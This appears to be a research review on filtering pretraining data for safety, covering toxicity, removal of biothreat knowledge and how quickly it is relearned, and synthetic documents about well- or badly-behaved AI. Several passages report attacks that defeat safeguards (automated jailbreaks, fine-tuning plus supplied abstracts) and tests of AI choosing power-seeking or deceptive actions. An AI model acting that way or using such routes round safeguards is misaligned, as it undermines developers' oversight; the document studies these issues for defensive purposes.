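| Treatment | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
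|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
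| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4-only model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering lowered its Toxigen score to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the C4-only model, and raised each model's loss by only 0.03.

Strong steering raises the loss much more. A loss of 2.60 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. With strong steering, that number rises to 18 for the C4-only model and 25 for the 4chan model. The loss therefore rises more for the 4chan model at the same strength setting, the opposite of what the overlap argument suggests, although the same setting may shift one model more than the other.

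Comparing the two models at similar toxicity is fairer. On Toxigen, the 4chan model still has a large advantage, since the C4-only model needs strong steering to reach 19.82. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage shrinks as the steering gets stronger. The C4-only model reaches 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 and the 4chan model reaches 14.28 at 2.85, which is nearly a tie. Steering may work better on Toxigen because the team trained its probes on that dataset.

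Steering is also a less common way to align a model than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better of two answers. Supervised fine-tuning left almost no difference between the models. The 4chan model started 8 points more toxic than the C4-only model on Toxigen and ended 1.7 points less toxic, so fine-tuning removed the extra toxicity, but the 4chan data gave little benefit beyond that. The gap was much larger after DPO, when the 4chan model scored 27.45 and the C4-only model scored 38.86.

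Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, but it stayed below the toxicity of the steered C4-only model. With DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% (26.88) and the RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%. The best share probably depends on the model and the method, and the paper recommends finding it by experiment.

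With strong steering, an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4-only model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

### Was it the toxicity or the forum?

Adding a whole source such as 4chan changes more than the amount of abuse in the training data. The posts are also short, anonymous and informal, and those in this experiment are mostly about politics. A model trained on two billion tokens of them may learn a direction for text that sounds like 4chan, and steering away from that direction would also lower toxicity. The experiment did not include toxic pages that a classifier had picked from many websites, which are what a toxicity filter removes.

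The 4chan models also trained on more text in total. A good control would add the same amount of harmless posts from a similar forum. Wang and colleagues used a similar control in the experiment on recognising toxicity described above, and only the toxic sentences helped. Their result makes it more likely that the abuse itself matters here too, but they tested recognition, not later training.

The amounts of 4chan text tested are also much larger than what toxicity classifiers usually remove, which is less than 1% of a corpus. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 5%, the Toxigen score after DPO fell by 5 points. At that rate, a typical toxicity filter would worsen the score after DPO by a point or less. This is a rough guess, since the effect may not be linear and most pages that such filters remove are milder than 4chan.

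The C4-only model was also trained on filtered data, because C4's word list had already been applied. The experiment therefore compares a filtered corpus with the same corpus plus one abusive website. A developer deciding whether to filter at all would want to know how the original, unfiltered pages, good and bad, affect later training.

Sam and colleagues ran a test closer to real document filtering. After identical post-training, and under ordinary text generation, their model pretrained only on safe pages was still less safe than the models whose pretraining included rewritten harmful pages and refusals from the 20% or 60% point onward. The model given this material from the start received more of it but was not the safest.

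Like the SafeLM results, this suggests that a model learns little about how to behave from text that contains nothing harmful. But this study had no unfiltered model for comparison, and filtering alone made only a small difference to SafeLM, so there is still only weak evidence that filtering makes alignment worse than not filtering.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence on the other side comes from filters that remove a technical subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They wanted a safeguard that further training could not easily remove from open-weight models.

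Their filter works by document and can run in two stages:

- The first stage checks each page against a list of technical terms that a language model drew up from about 24,000 scientific documents. Pages with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus.
- The second stage passes the remaining pages to a classifier, which decides whether a page is about the unwanted subject or only shares some of its vocabulary.

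The strong version of the filter skips the second stage, the classifier, and deletes every page that the list catches. It removed 8.42% of pages from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from the final 50 billion tokens. The weak version filtered the main stage in the same way but used the classifier in the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96% of pages. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

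Models trained on the filtered text scored at chance on one version of a test of the unwanted knowledge, and well below the unfiltered model on another version. Their scores on other subjects did not clearly drop. The test uses fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which was not an attempt to restore the knowledge, also left the filtered models knowing no more about the subject than before. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to a forbidden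 subject.

This durability is valuable because alignment training often lacks it. But 300 million tokens is not much text for a determined attacker, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and mention that the test and its document collection cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful knowledge supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer without a particular scientific abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did badly on these questions until they were given the abstracts, and then did well. An assistant that can search the web could therefore find what its training left out. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but an attack that combined further training with the abstracts defeated every defence.

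*Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering leaves later training with less to suppress, and that the two kinds of safeguard protect against different attacks. It doesn't show that a filtered model learns good behavior more easily, because its models had no instruction or alignment training. The closest direct evidence on that question is Rathi and Radford's refusal test, in which removing medical words helped but removing whole medical pages did not.

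Anthropic reports a smaller effect on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove pages with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models from scratch with and without those pages, using the same number of training examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%.

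Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so filtering had little of this knowledge to remove. Scores on prose, code and general subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

The study also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues tested six ways of finding harmful pages on synthetic examples. A large model given a written description of harmful content had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small trained classifier. Running the large model on everything would have taken too much compute, so the team tried using it to recheck the small classifier's results. Models trained on data filtered this way learned slightly more of the harmful material than models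 trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better alone, perhaps because real web pages look different from the synthetic examples.

### How long does the ignorance last?

Chen and colleagues left open how much of the removed knowledge an attacker could restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) suggests that filtered models may relearn a subject much faster than *Deep Ignorance* implies. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the text in FineWeb-Edu, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters.

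One study measured how much medical text each filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Larger models didn't need more text than smaller ones.

The gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million probably comes largely from what the two studies measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers, and a model can improve at this by picking up their style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was also small and trained on little text, so the filtered model had less medical knowledge to catch up on. Both results can be right, but a claim that a filter resists a given amount of training is hard to interpret without knowing the test.

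Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make the ignorance last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical pages that the filter had removed. An ordinary step makes the model better at predicting a page, and these steps made it worse. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η∇L(kept pages) and θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed pages),

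where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the prediction loss, η is the size of an ordinary step, and *c* was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It did slightly worse than the filtered model on general text and on biology questions.

The same approach worked much less well after pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi applied a standard method for erasing knowledge to the finished filtered model, the model needed only 1.5 times as much text to catch up as it did without the erasing. The gap may last only if a model lacks the knowledge while its other abilities are forming, though neither study tests that directly.

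### Removing stories about bad AI, or adding stories about good AI

Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out research on how AI systems could deceive people and documents that encourage them to do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. A model learns how an "AI assistant" behaves partly from what people have written about AI, which includes a lot of science fiction about murderous machines and research papers about deception. If the model applies these descriptions to its own role, pretraining could make it behave worse.

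The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, the team used a word list to remove most discussion of AI and any text that portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of all pages. The other two were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

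The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each asking them to choose between two actions in an invented situation, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to the AI's own. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and generated synthetic documents for these. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action.

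| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, and adding good examples helped much more. A model guessing between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the unfiltered model and the one with bad examples were close to guessing. The 51% is therefore not evidence of a settled preference for misbehaving. The 9% is far enough from chance to indicate a preference for the good option.

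All four models then received the same post-training, which consisted of about 2 million conversations followed by DPO. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model picked the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. This means 25 points of the original 36-point gap remained after post-training. Adding good examples also reduced bad actions more than filtering did after post-training.

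However, the safety examples in post-training mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI started out worse than the unfiltered model but behaved better than it after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that later training has a clearer target when a model has had many examples of a kind of bad behavior. But this model had already improved sharply in an earlier stage of pretraining, while it was still being trained on the bad examples, and the team can't explain why. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining made the finished model worse. The first model's improvement is therefore only weak evidence that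 bad examples help.

The large effect of the good examples also depends on how closely they match the test. Some test questions had matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 per question on average. The other questions covered similar dilemmas in the same format, and the same language model wrote both sets of questions. The benefit was much smaller when the team instead used fiction with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion.

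Filtering can be combined with adding documents that contain good examples. A model trained with both did about as well as one with good examples alone, or slightly better. Neither method reduced general ability much. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the unfiltered assistant scored 49%, the filtered one 48%, and the one with good examples throughout pretraining 45%. Each model comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

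The filter in this experiment removed text about both well-behaved and misbehaving AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the bad examples. A domain blocklist would probably be a poor way to do either kind of filtering, since news sites, forums and fiction archives all discuss AI along with many other topics.

### Do good examples survive later training?

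Other researchers soon tested whether added documents still affect larger models after heavier training. These experiments did not include a model trained on filtered data, but they are relevant to filtering because they measure how much pretraining text still influences a finished assistant.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. They did this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about misbehaving AI, and gave a third no midtraining. All three then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without any safety training.

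On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most open-ended conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents had similar results, and both did at least as well as the copy that skipped the stage. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies' average results did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may help by making the model more aware of alignment as a subject. This would fit the 4chan experiment, where training on bad examples led to a better finished model. But in OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning changed behavior more than the documents did. The experiment also included no safety training, so it doesn't show whether either set would make such training easier.

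Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few later examples can outweigh a great many documents. They invented a world where AI dispatchers assign trading runs to crews of sailors. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents in which the dispatchers either followed a charter of fair rules or chose the cheapest crew.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In new cases where the approaches led to different choices, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew instead, this fell to 13%. The model could still describe the charter and still said it preferred rules to profit, at about the same rate as before.

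Documents helped more when the later examples agreed with them. In another test, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but never required two of its seven rules. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Anthropic has reported better results with documents explaining the principles a model should follow. Training on 41 million tokens of these documents made later alignment training more effective at every amount of alignment training tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents based on a written constitution can improve a model's behavior as an agent, and that the improvement can last through reinforcement learning.

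These findings are compatible if early documents mainly affect how a model interprets later examples. In Anthropic's experiments, the later training encouraged the same behavior as the documents, whereas in the 2% experiment a few of the examples encouraged the opposite. Similarly, filtering may make little difference to a model that receives thorough, consistent alignment training, but it may matter more when that training leaves gaps.

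### Can knowledge and concepts explain the difference?

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on propensities, meaning tendencies such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. Almost any fluent model can write an insult, but describing a dangerous procedure requires specific facts. The paper offers this distinction to explain why its filtered models kept their safeguards while filtered versions of SafeLM did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones.

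The difference between knowledge and concepts may explain why filtering out toxicity could also do harm. Knowledge here means particular facts, while a concept is a category that the model can apply to new cases, such as "insult" or "request for help with a crime". An assistant can do its job without dangerous facts, but it needs the concepts to decide when to refuse.

How well filtering works depends partly on how common the unwanted text is. Suppose 20 pages in a corpus explain a dangerous fact, and 20 million pages contain abuse. A filter that catches 95% of each leaves one page with the fact and a million pages with abuse. One page may be too little for the model to learn the fact reliably, but a million pages are enough for it to learn both what abuse is and how to write it.

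The distinction fits several of the results:

- Rathi and Radford's models could learn to tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, even after filtering had removed most of their medical knowledge. The gap narrowed as the models grew. So a model can have the category without the facts.
- Models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information from the prompt. Filtering had taken away the facts but had not taught them when to decline, which needs a concept and some training in how to act on it.
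- In the dispatcher experiment, the model kept its knowledge of the charter while its behavior reversed. Knowing the rules was not enough to make it follow them.

*Alignment Pretraining* fits less well with the idea that a model has to understand misbehavior in order to avoid it, because removing nearly all discussion of AI improved the base model's test results. One explanation is that the test measured how the base model expected an AI to act, before any training in how to behave. Deleting bad examples can make the model expect less misbehavior, even if it also leaves the model with a less clear concept of misbehavior for later training to use. The paper's documents about well-behaved AI may avoid this trade-off, because they often show the AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, which gives the model both the concept and a good example to follow.

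Real text also mixes knowledge with concepts. For example, some models worked out harmful answers from drug warnings. A strict filter for dangerous biology may also remove news reports and policy debates that would help a model recognise a dangerous request. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments didn't test this, because their models never had to refuse anything.

For document-level filters, the distinction suggests removing detailed technical pages and keeping pages that discuss a danger in general terms. It also suggests more caution with toxicity filters, because the pages they remove are among the few places a model can learn what abuse looks like and how people respond to it. A classifier can make this distinction only roughly, as HarmFormer's errors on reports of hateful incidents show.

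This is harder still with a source-level filter, because dangerous technical details often appear in scientific journals and on preprint servers, and blocking those would remove a lot of ordinary science. An abusive forum is easier to block, but the 4chan results suggest that blocking one could make a model slightly harder to detoxify. The effect may be small, because a blocklist leaves in the arguments, insults and apologies on general websites, and a model can learn the concept of toxicity from those.

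## What can developers do short of deleting a site or a page?

Deleting a page removes everything a model could have learned from it, useful or not, and developers have to choose what to delete before they can see how the finished model behaves. They can instead keep the text and label it, show the model harmful passages without training it to produce them, or leave the crawl unfiltered and train a model large enough to perform well anyway. They can also keep deleting pages but correct the filter's mistakes, or rewrite harmful pages, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM.

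### Addresses as labels

A method called MeCo puts the name of a page's host before its text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, do this for the first 90% of training, so that a Wikipedia article begins with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the address but doesn't learn to predict it. For a page with tokens x₁ to xₙ from host *u*, the loss is

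L = −Σ log p(x_t | *u*, x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

MeCo leaves out the pages' addresses for the last 10% of training because a model that always sees an address comes to depend on it. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for standard training and 56.7% for MeCo.

These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. At three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, the gain was 0.2 to 0.6 points. Each figure comes from one run. Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the standard training three times, and the average barely changed, but whole runs probably vary more.

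Replacing each host's name with a random string worked equally well, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which pages come from the same host, rather than from the names themselves. That fits Ostendorff's finding that hosts account for about half of the variation in page scores.

If a prompt begins with a site's address, the model tends to write like that site. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts from prompts that began with Wikipedia's address, and scored them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on human-labelled comments. MeCo's texts were several times less toxic than those a standard model wrote without the address. The address also reduced the standard model's toxicity, but by a smaller amount. The choice of site can also affect accuracy. On a test of common sense, 4chan's address lowered MeCo's score from 54.7% to 53.6%, while a trivia site's address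 raised it to 60.9%.

An encyclopedia article is calm whatever its subject, so some of the drop in toxicity probably comes from a change of genre. The test also used no hostile prompts, and the team didn't study post-training, so it is unclear how much of this control a finished assistant would keep.

Other researchers have only partly reproduced the gain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and included the full address on 90% of pages throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched a standard one trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Their version of MeCo showed no gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

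*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation based on experiments with artificial languages. A model trained with a label on every document learns less well to infer the kind of text from the text itself, so it does worse when the prompt is short.

Labels can describe quality as well as source. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), educational scores rounded to three levels gave no gain, but finer scores worked about as well as URLs. Using both gave no lasting advantage over using either alone.

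MeCo drops no pages, so it doesn't change the share of AAL in the corpus. However, steering the model towards Wikipedia would presumably steer it towards WME. None of these studies measured the effect on dialect.

### Toxicity labels

An earlier method labels text by its content. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. About 4% of samples scored 0.5 or more, and 35% scored below 0.1. The team labelled nine tenths of the toxic group and at least half of the harmless group, in one of two ways:

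- MEDA adds a number, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for harmless ones.
- INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

To get harmless text from the trained model, the user starts the prompt with the harmless label. The table shows how much each method reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The figures for using labels only in training are differences between other reported figures.

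| Method | Reduction in toxic generation |
|---|---|
| Toxic samples replaced with harmless ones | 17% |
| INST, label in training only | About 7% |
| MEDA, label in training only | About 11% |
| MEDA, label in training and prompt | 54% |
| INST, label in training and prompt | 61% |

Labelling alone reduced toxic generation less than filtering did, and nearly all of the benefit came from using the label in the prompt. In the model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced toxic generation by 69.5%, while filtering reduced it by 19.6%. The evaluation was circular in the same way as Longpre and colleagues' experiment, because Perspective both supplied the labels and scored the output.

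INST raised scores by 1.3% on four tests of detecting offensive text, with 32 labelled examples in each prompt, even though a model could come to rely on INST's labels instead of the text. Replacing toxic samples with harmless ones raised scores by 2.5%, which conflicts with the evidence that filtering weakens recognition of toxicity. Removing whole documents without replacing them lowered scores by 8%. The difference suggests that replacing the lost text helps, but the 8% comes from one small model, and small models tend to give erratic results when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

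Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's toxicity scores are biased against marginalised groups. If Perspective labels harmless African American Language (AAL) as toxic, a model trained with those labels will learn to avoid AAL whenever the prompt asks for harmless text. The model can still learn to read the dialect from those pages, which it couldn't do if developers deleted them.

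A user can also use the labels to ask for toxic text. SafeLM's tags are a later form of labelling. Li and colleagues used MEDA and INST as baselines in their 4chan experiment.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Labelled training still teaches the model to predict toxic sentences. Wang and colleagues avoid this by changing the loss. Their model reads a whole document, but they sort its tokens into low-risk and high-risk ones and minimise

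L = −Σ_low log p(x_t) − Σ_high f(x_t).

In the simpler version, f is 0, so the toxic tokens serve only as context, much like the medical words in Rathi and Radford's token masking. In the other version, f is log(1 − p(x_t)), which penalises the model for giving a toxic token a high probability.

Both versions showed the gain in recognition described earlier without the increase in toxic writing that came with normal training on the same documents. They kept this advantage after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, while the simpler version did not. Of the methods here, this one most directly addresses the worry that filtering removes the examples a model needs to recognise abuse. But the experiment covered only the end of one model's training, and it relied on a toxicity classifier to find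 the sentences. If the classifier marks AAL as high-risk, the model gets less practice at writing it.

### IF-Guide

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, look for harmful training text by its effect on the model rather than by how it reads. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one piece of training text counted slightly more. In simplified form, the score of a token *x* is

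S(*x*) = (g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(*x*).

The last factor is the direction in which training on the token pushes the model's parameters. The first is the direction that makes toxic continuations more likely and harmless ones less likely, averaged over thousands of examples. H describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. A high score means that learning to predict the token also makes the model more toxic.

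Deleting the documents with the highest influence worked badly, since lowering toxicity by a third meant removing half the corpus. IF-Guide instead selects individual tokens, mostly from documents where high influence scores cluster. It adds a neighbouring token to each and stops at 2% of the corpus. During training it reverses the loss on these tokens, so the model learns to make them less likely.

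The table shows results for a model with 1 billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxic according to Detoxify | Toxic according to a second classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 45% | 46% | 18.5 |
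| Toxicity classifier | 36% | 41% | 18.6 |
| DPO after pretraining | 43% | 41% | 19.1 |
| A second model steering each word | 14% | 28% | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity ninefold as measured by Detoxify, but only 2.4-fold as measured by the second classifier, which is meant to detect subtler insults. The second figure is probably fairer, because Detoxify was also used to choose the toxic examples that defined the scores. Even that reduction is larger than either filter achieved.

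The model's ordinary writing got worse, with perplexity rising by 19% and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage falling from 51% to 46%. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of a billion tokens and expect less damage with more data. They also tried the method as further training on finished models, which cut toxic generation about four- to eightfold and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. This looks like the better option for a developer who already has a model.

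Scoring takes a lot of computation. On a high-end graphics processor (an Nvidia H100), scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with a billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with shortcuts and a 160-million-parameter model. Gao and colleagues needed about 9.6 hours on the same kind of processor to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model on each billion tokens, so even the faster scoring takes nearly as long as training a small model. Scoring would be a smaller share of the computation for a large model if a small model could still find the right tokens, but the largest model that the researchers who tested scoring trained this way had 2.8 billion parameters. They say the method is not yet practical for commercial models.

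The paper doesn't test whether the models can still recognise toxicity. In ordinary models, including one trained with DPO, the middle layers begin to predict toxic words that the final layers may suppress. The IF-Guide model's layers hardly predict them. The model may have learned not to produce such words, or it may represent their meaning less well. The paper also doesn't test the effects on dialect. Penalising dialect by mistake could do more damage than deleting it, because the penalty actively trains the model not to write the selected tokens.

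### Keeping everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto ask whether filters still help when computation is plentiful. They filtered a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl in five ways. The loosest filter, which required common English words, kept 50% of the text, and the strictest, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each filtered version, often repeating the same text many times.

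The smallest models did better on filtered text however long they trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text than on text from any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point earlier. The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, so the team also tried one with 100 million, but unfiltered text still gave better results.

Even adding documents with their words in random order improved models with 330 million parameters, if the models trained for long enough. A model can still learn from scrambled text that "France" and "Paris" go together.

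The more text there is, the more computation it takes for unfiltered text to beat filtered text. In a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text selected by RefinedWeb's filters after one pass through 670 million tokens, but it took ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues fitted this trend in models of up to 7 billion parameters and estimate that all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would beat the filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. This is a long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested. They expect filters to remain useful while computation is scarce.

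The researchers measured how well the models predicted three cleaned or synthetic corpora, and checked the trend on a few benchmarks. They didn't measure toxicity, refusals or any other safety behavior, and the models had no post-training. Their result is therefore an argument against quality filters, but it provides little evidence about harm filters. They suggest that large models learn to keep junk separate from useful text. A large model may do the same with abuse and still write it when prompted to.

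Keeping everything would also restore the AAL that quality classifiers remove, but AAL would still be rare, as it is even in lightly filtered text.

### Separate thresholds

Most developers will go on filtering for now, so it is worth asking whether they can make the filters fairer. The obvious adjustment is a more lenient threshold for everyone, but that doesn't close the gap. Ghimire found more false positives for AAL than for WME at every threshold. A developer could instead set two thresholds so that harmless text has the same chance of removal in either dialect:

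P(s ≥ τ_AAL | harmless, AAL) = P(s ≥ τ_WME | harmless, WME).

To apply this rule, a program has to identify the dialect of each page. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates dialect with the same tweet-trained detector that Deas and colleagues found unreliable on web pages, so most of the pages that benefited from the lenient threshold would probably not be in AAL.

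A lenient threshold also lets through more abuse written in the dialect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, warn that this gives the dialect's speakers less protection in content moderation. The trade-off may be milder in pretraining, where the extra abuse isn't directed at anyone and the model might learn to recognise it.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the classifier ranks text in the wrong order. If affectionate and hostile uses of a word get the same score, any threshold keeps both or drops both. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in which four models judged harmless uses of reclaimed slurs correctly only 18% to 40% of the time, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Better labels in the classifier's training data might help more than a new threshold. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which annotators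 who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

Tests of dialect thresholds in a pretraining filter are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest work is on classifiers that detect toxic posts. For example, *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports error rates by dialect.

Developers could also set different thresholds for different types of site, since a site's type is easier to determine than a page's dialect. In the invented corpus used earlier, 78% of the pages that the classifier drops from forums are harmful, compared with only 17% of those it drops from ordinary sites, where harmful pages are rare. A stricter threshold for forums and a more lenient one elsewhere would therefore discard less harmless text than a single threshold. But it would also remove more text in that example's dialect,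 because its speakers write on forums. No developer of the pipelines described above reports using such thresholds, though Badoni and colleagues tested a related idea, combining site scores with a classifier.

### Asking speakers to check

Human raters can catch mistakes in automatic toxicity scores. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared a standard model with one trained on heavily filtered text. Automatic scores rated continuations of tweets in African American Language (AAL) as much more toxic than continuations of tweets in White Mainstream English (WME), but human raters found them about equally toxic. The paper also comes close to the missing test of how filtering affects a model's handling of AAL. Models predicted AAL less well than WME, and detoxifying them widened the gap.

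In an audit, speakers of a dialect would read a sample of removed pages and say which ones the filter should have kept. A random sample would contain too little AAL. By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's word list removed roughly 30 million documents, of which the detector classed about 166,000 as AAL. A random sample of a thousand would include about five of these, and perhaps two or three would contain genuine AAL. Auditors would have to use the detector to find candidates, and would miss any AAL that the detector misses.

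The reading takes little time. A sample of 400 genuine AAL pages is enough to estimate the share of wrong removals to within about 5 percentage points. At two minutes a page, three readers would need about 40 hours between them, plus the time to discard false candidates. Deas and colleagues' annotators did much of this work when they read texts that C4 had kept and removed. They disagreed over which texts were stereotyped, which suggests that an audit should use narrow questions. The next step would be to change the filter based on the findings, train a model on the result and test it with AAL speakers. Neither Deas and colleagues nor Stranisci and colleagues, who had students review removed sentences, took this step.

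### Cost, information and second thoughts

| Option | What the developer must know about each page | Main cost | Changing course after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address labels | Its host | Almost none | Name a different site in the prompt |
| Toxicity labels | A classifier's score | Scoring the corpus | Change or drop the label in the prompt |
| Toxic text as context only | Which sentences are toxic | Scoring every sentence | More training |
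| IF-Guide | The influence of each token | At least 7.5 processor hours per billion tokens | More training |
| No filter | Nothing | A much larger training run | Post-training can still suppress bad habits |
| Separate thresholds | A score, and the dialect or type of site | A second classifier, and labelled text to set the thresholds | More training on the lost pages |
| Audit by speakers | Nothing, except for pages in the sample | Readers' time | More training on the lost pages |

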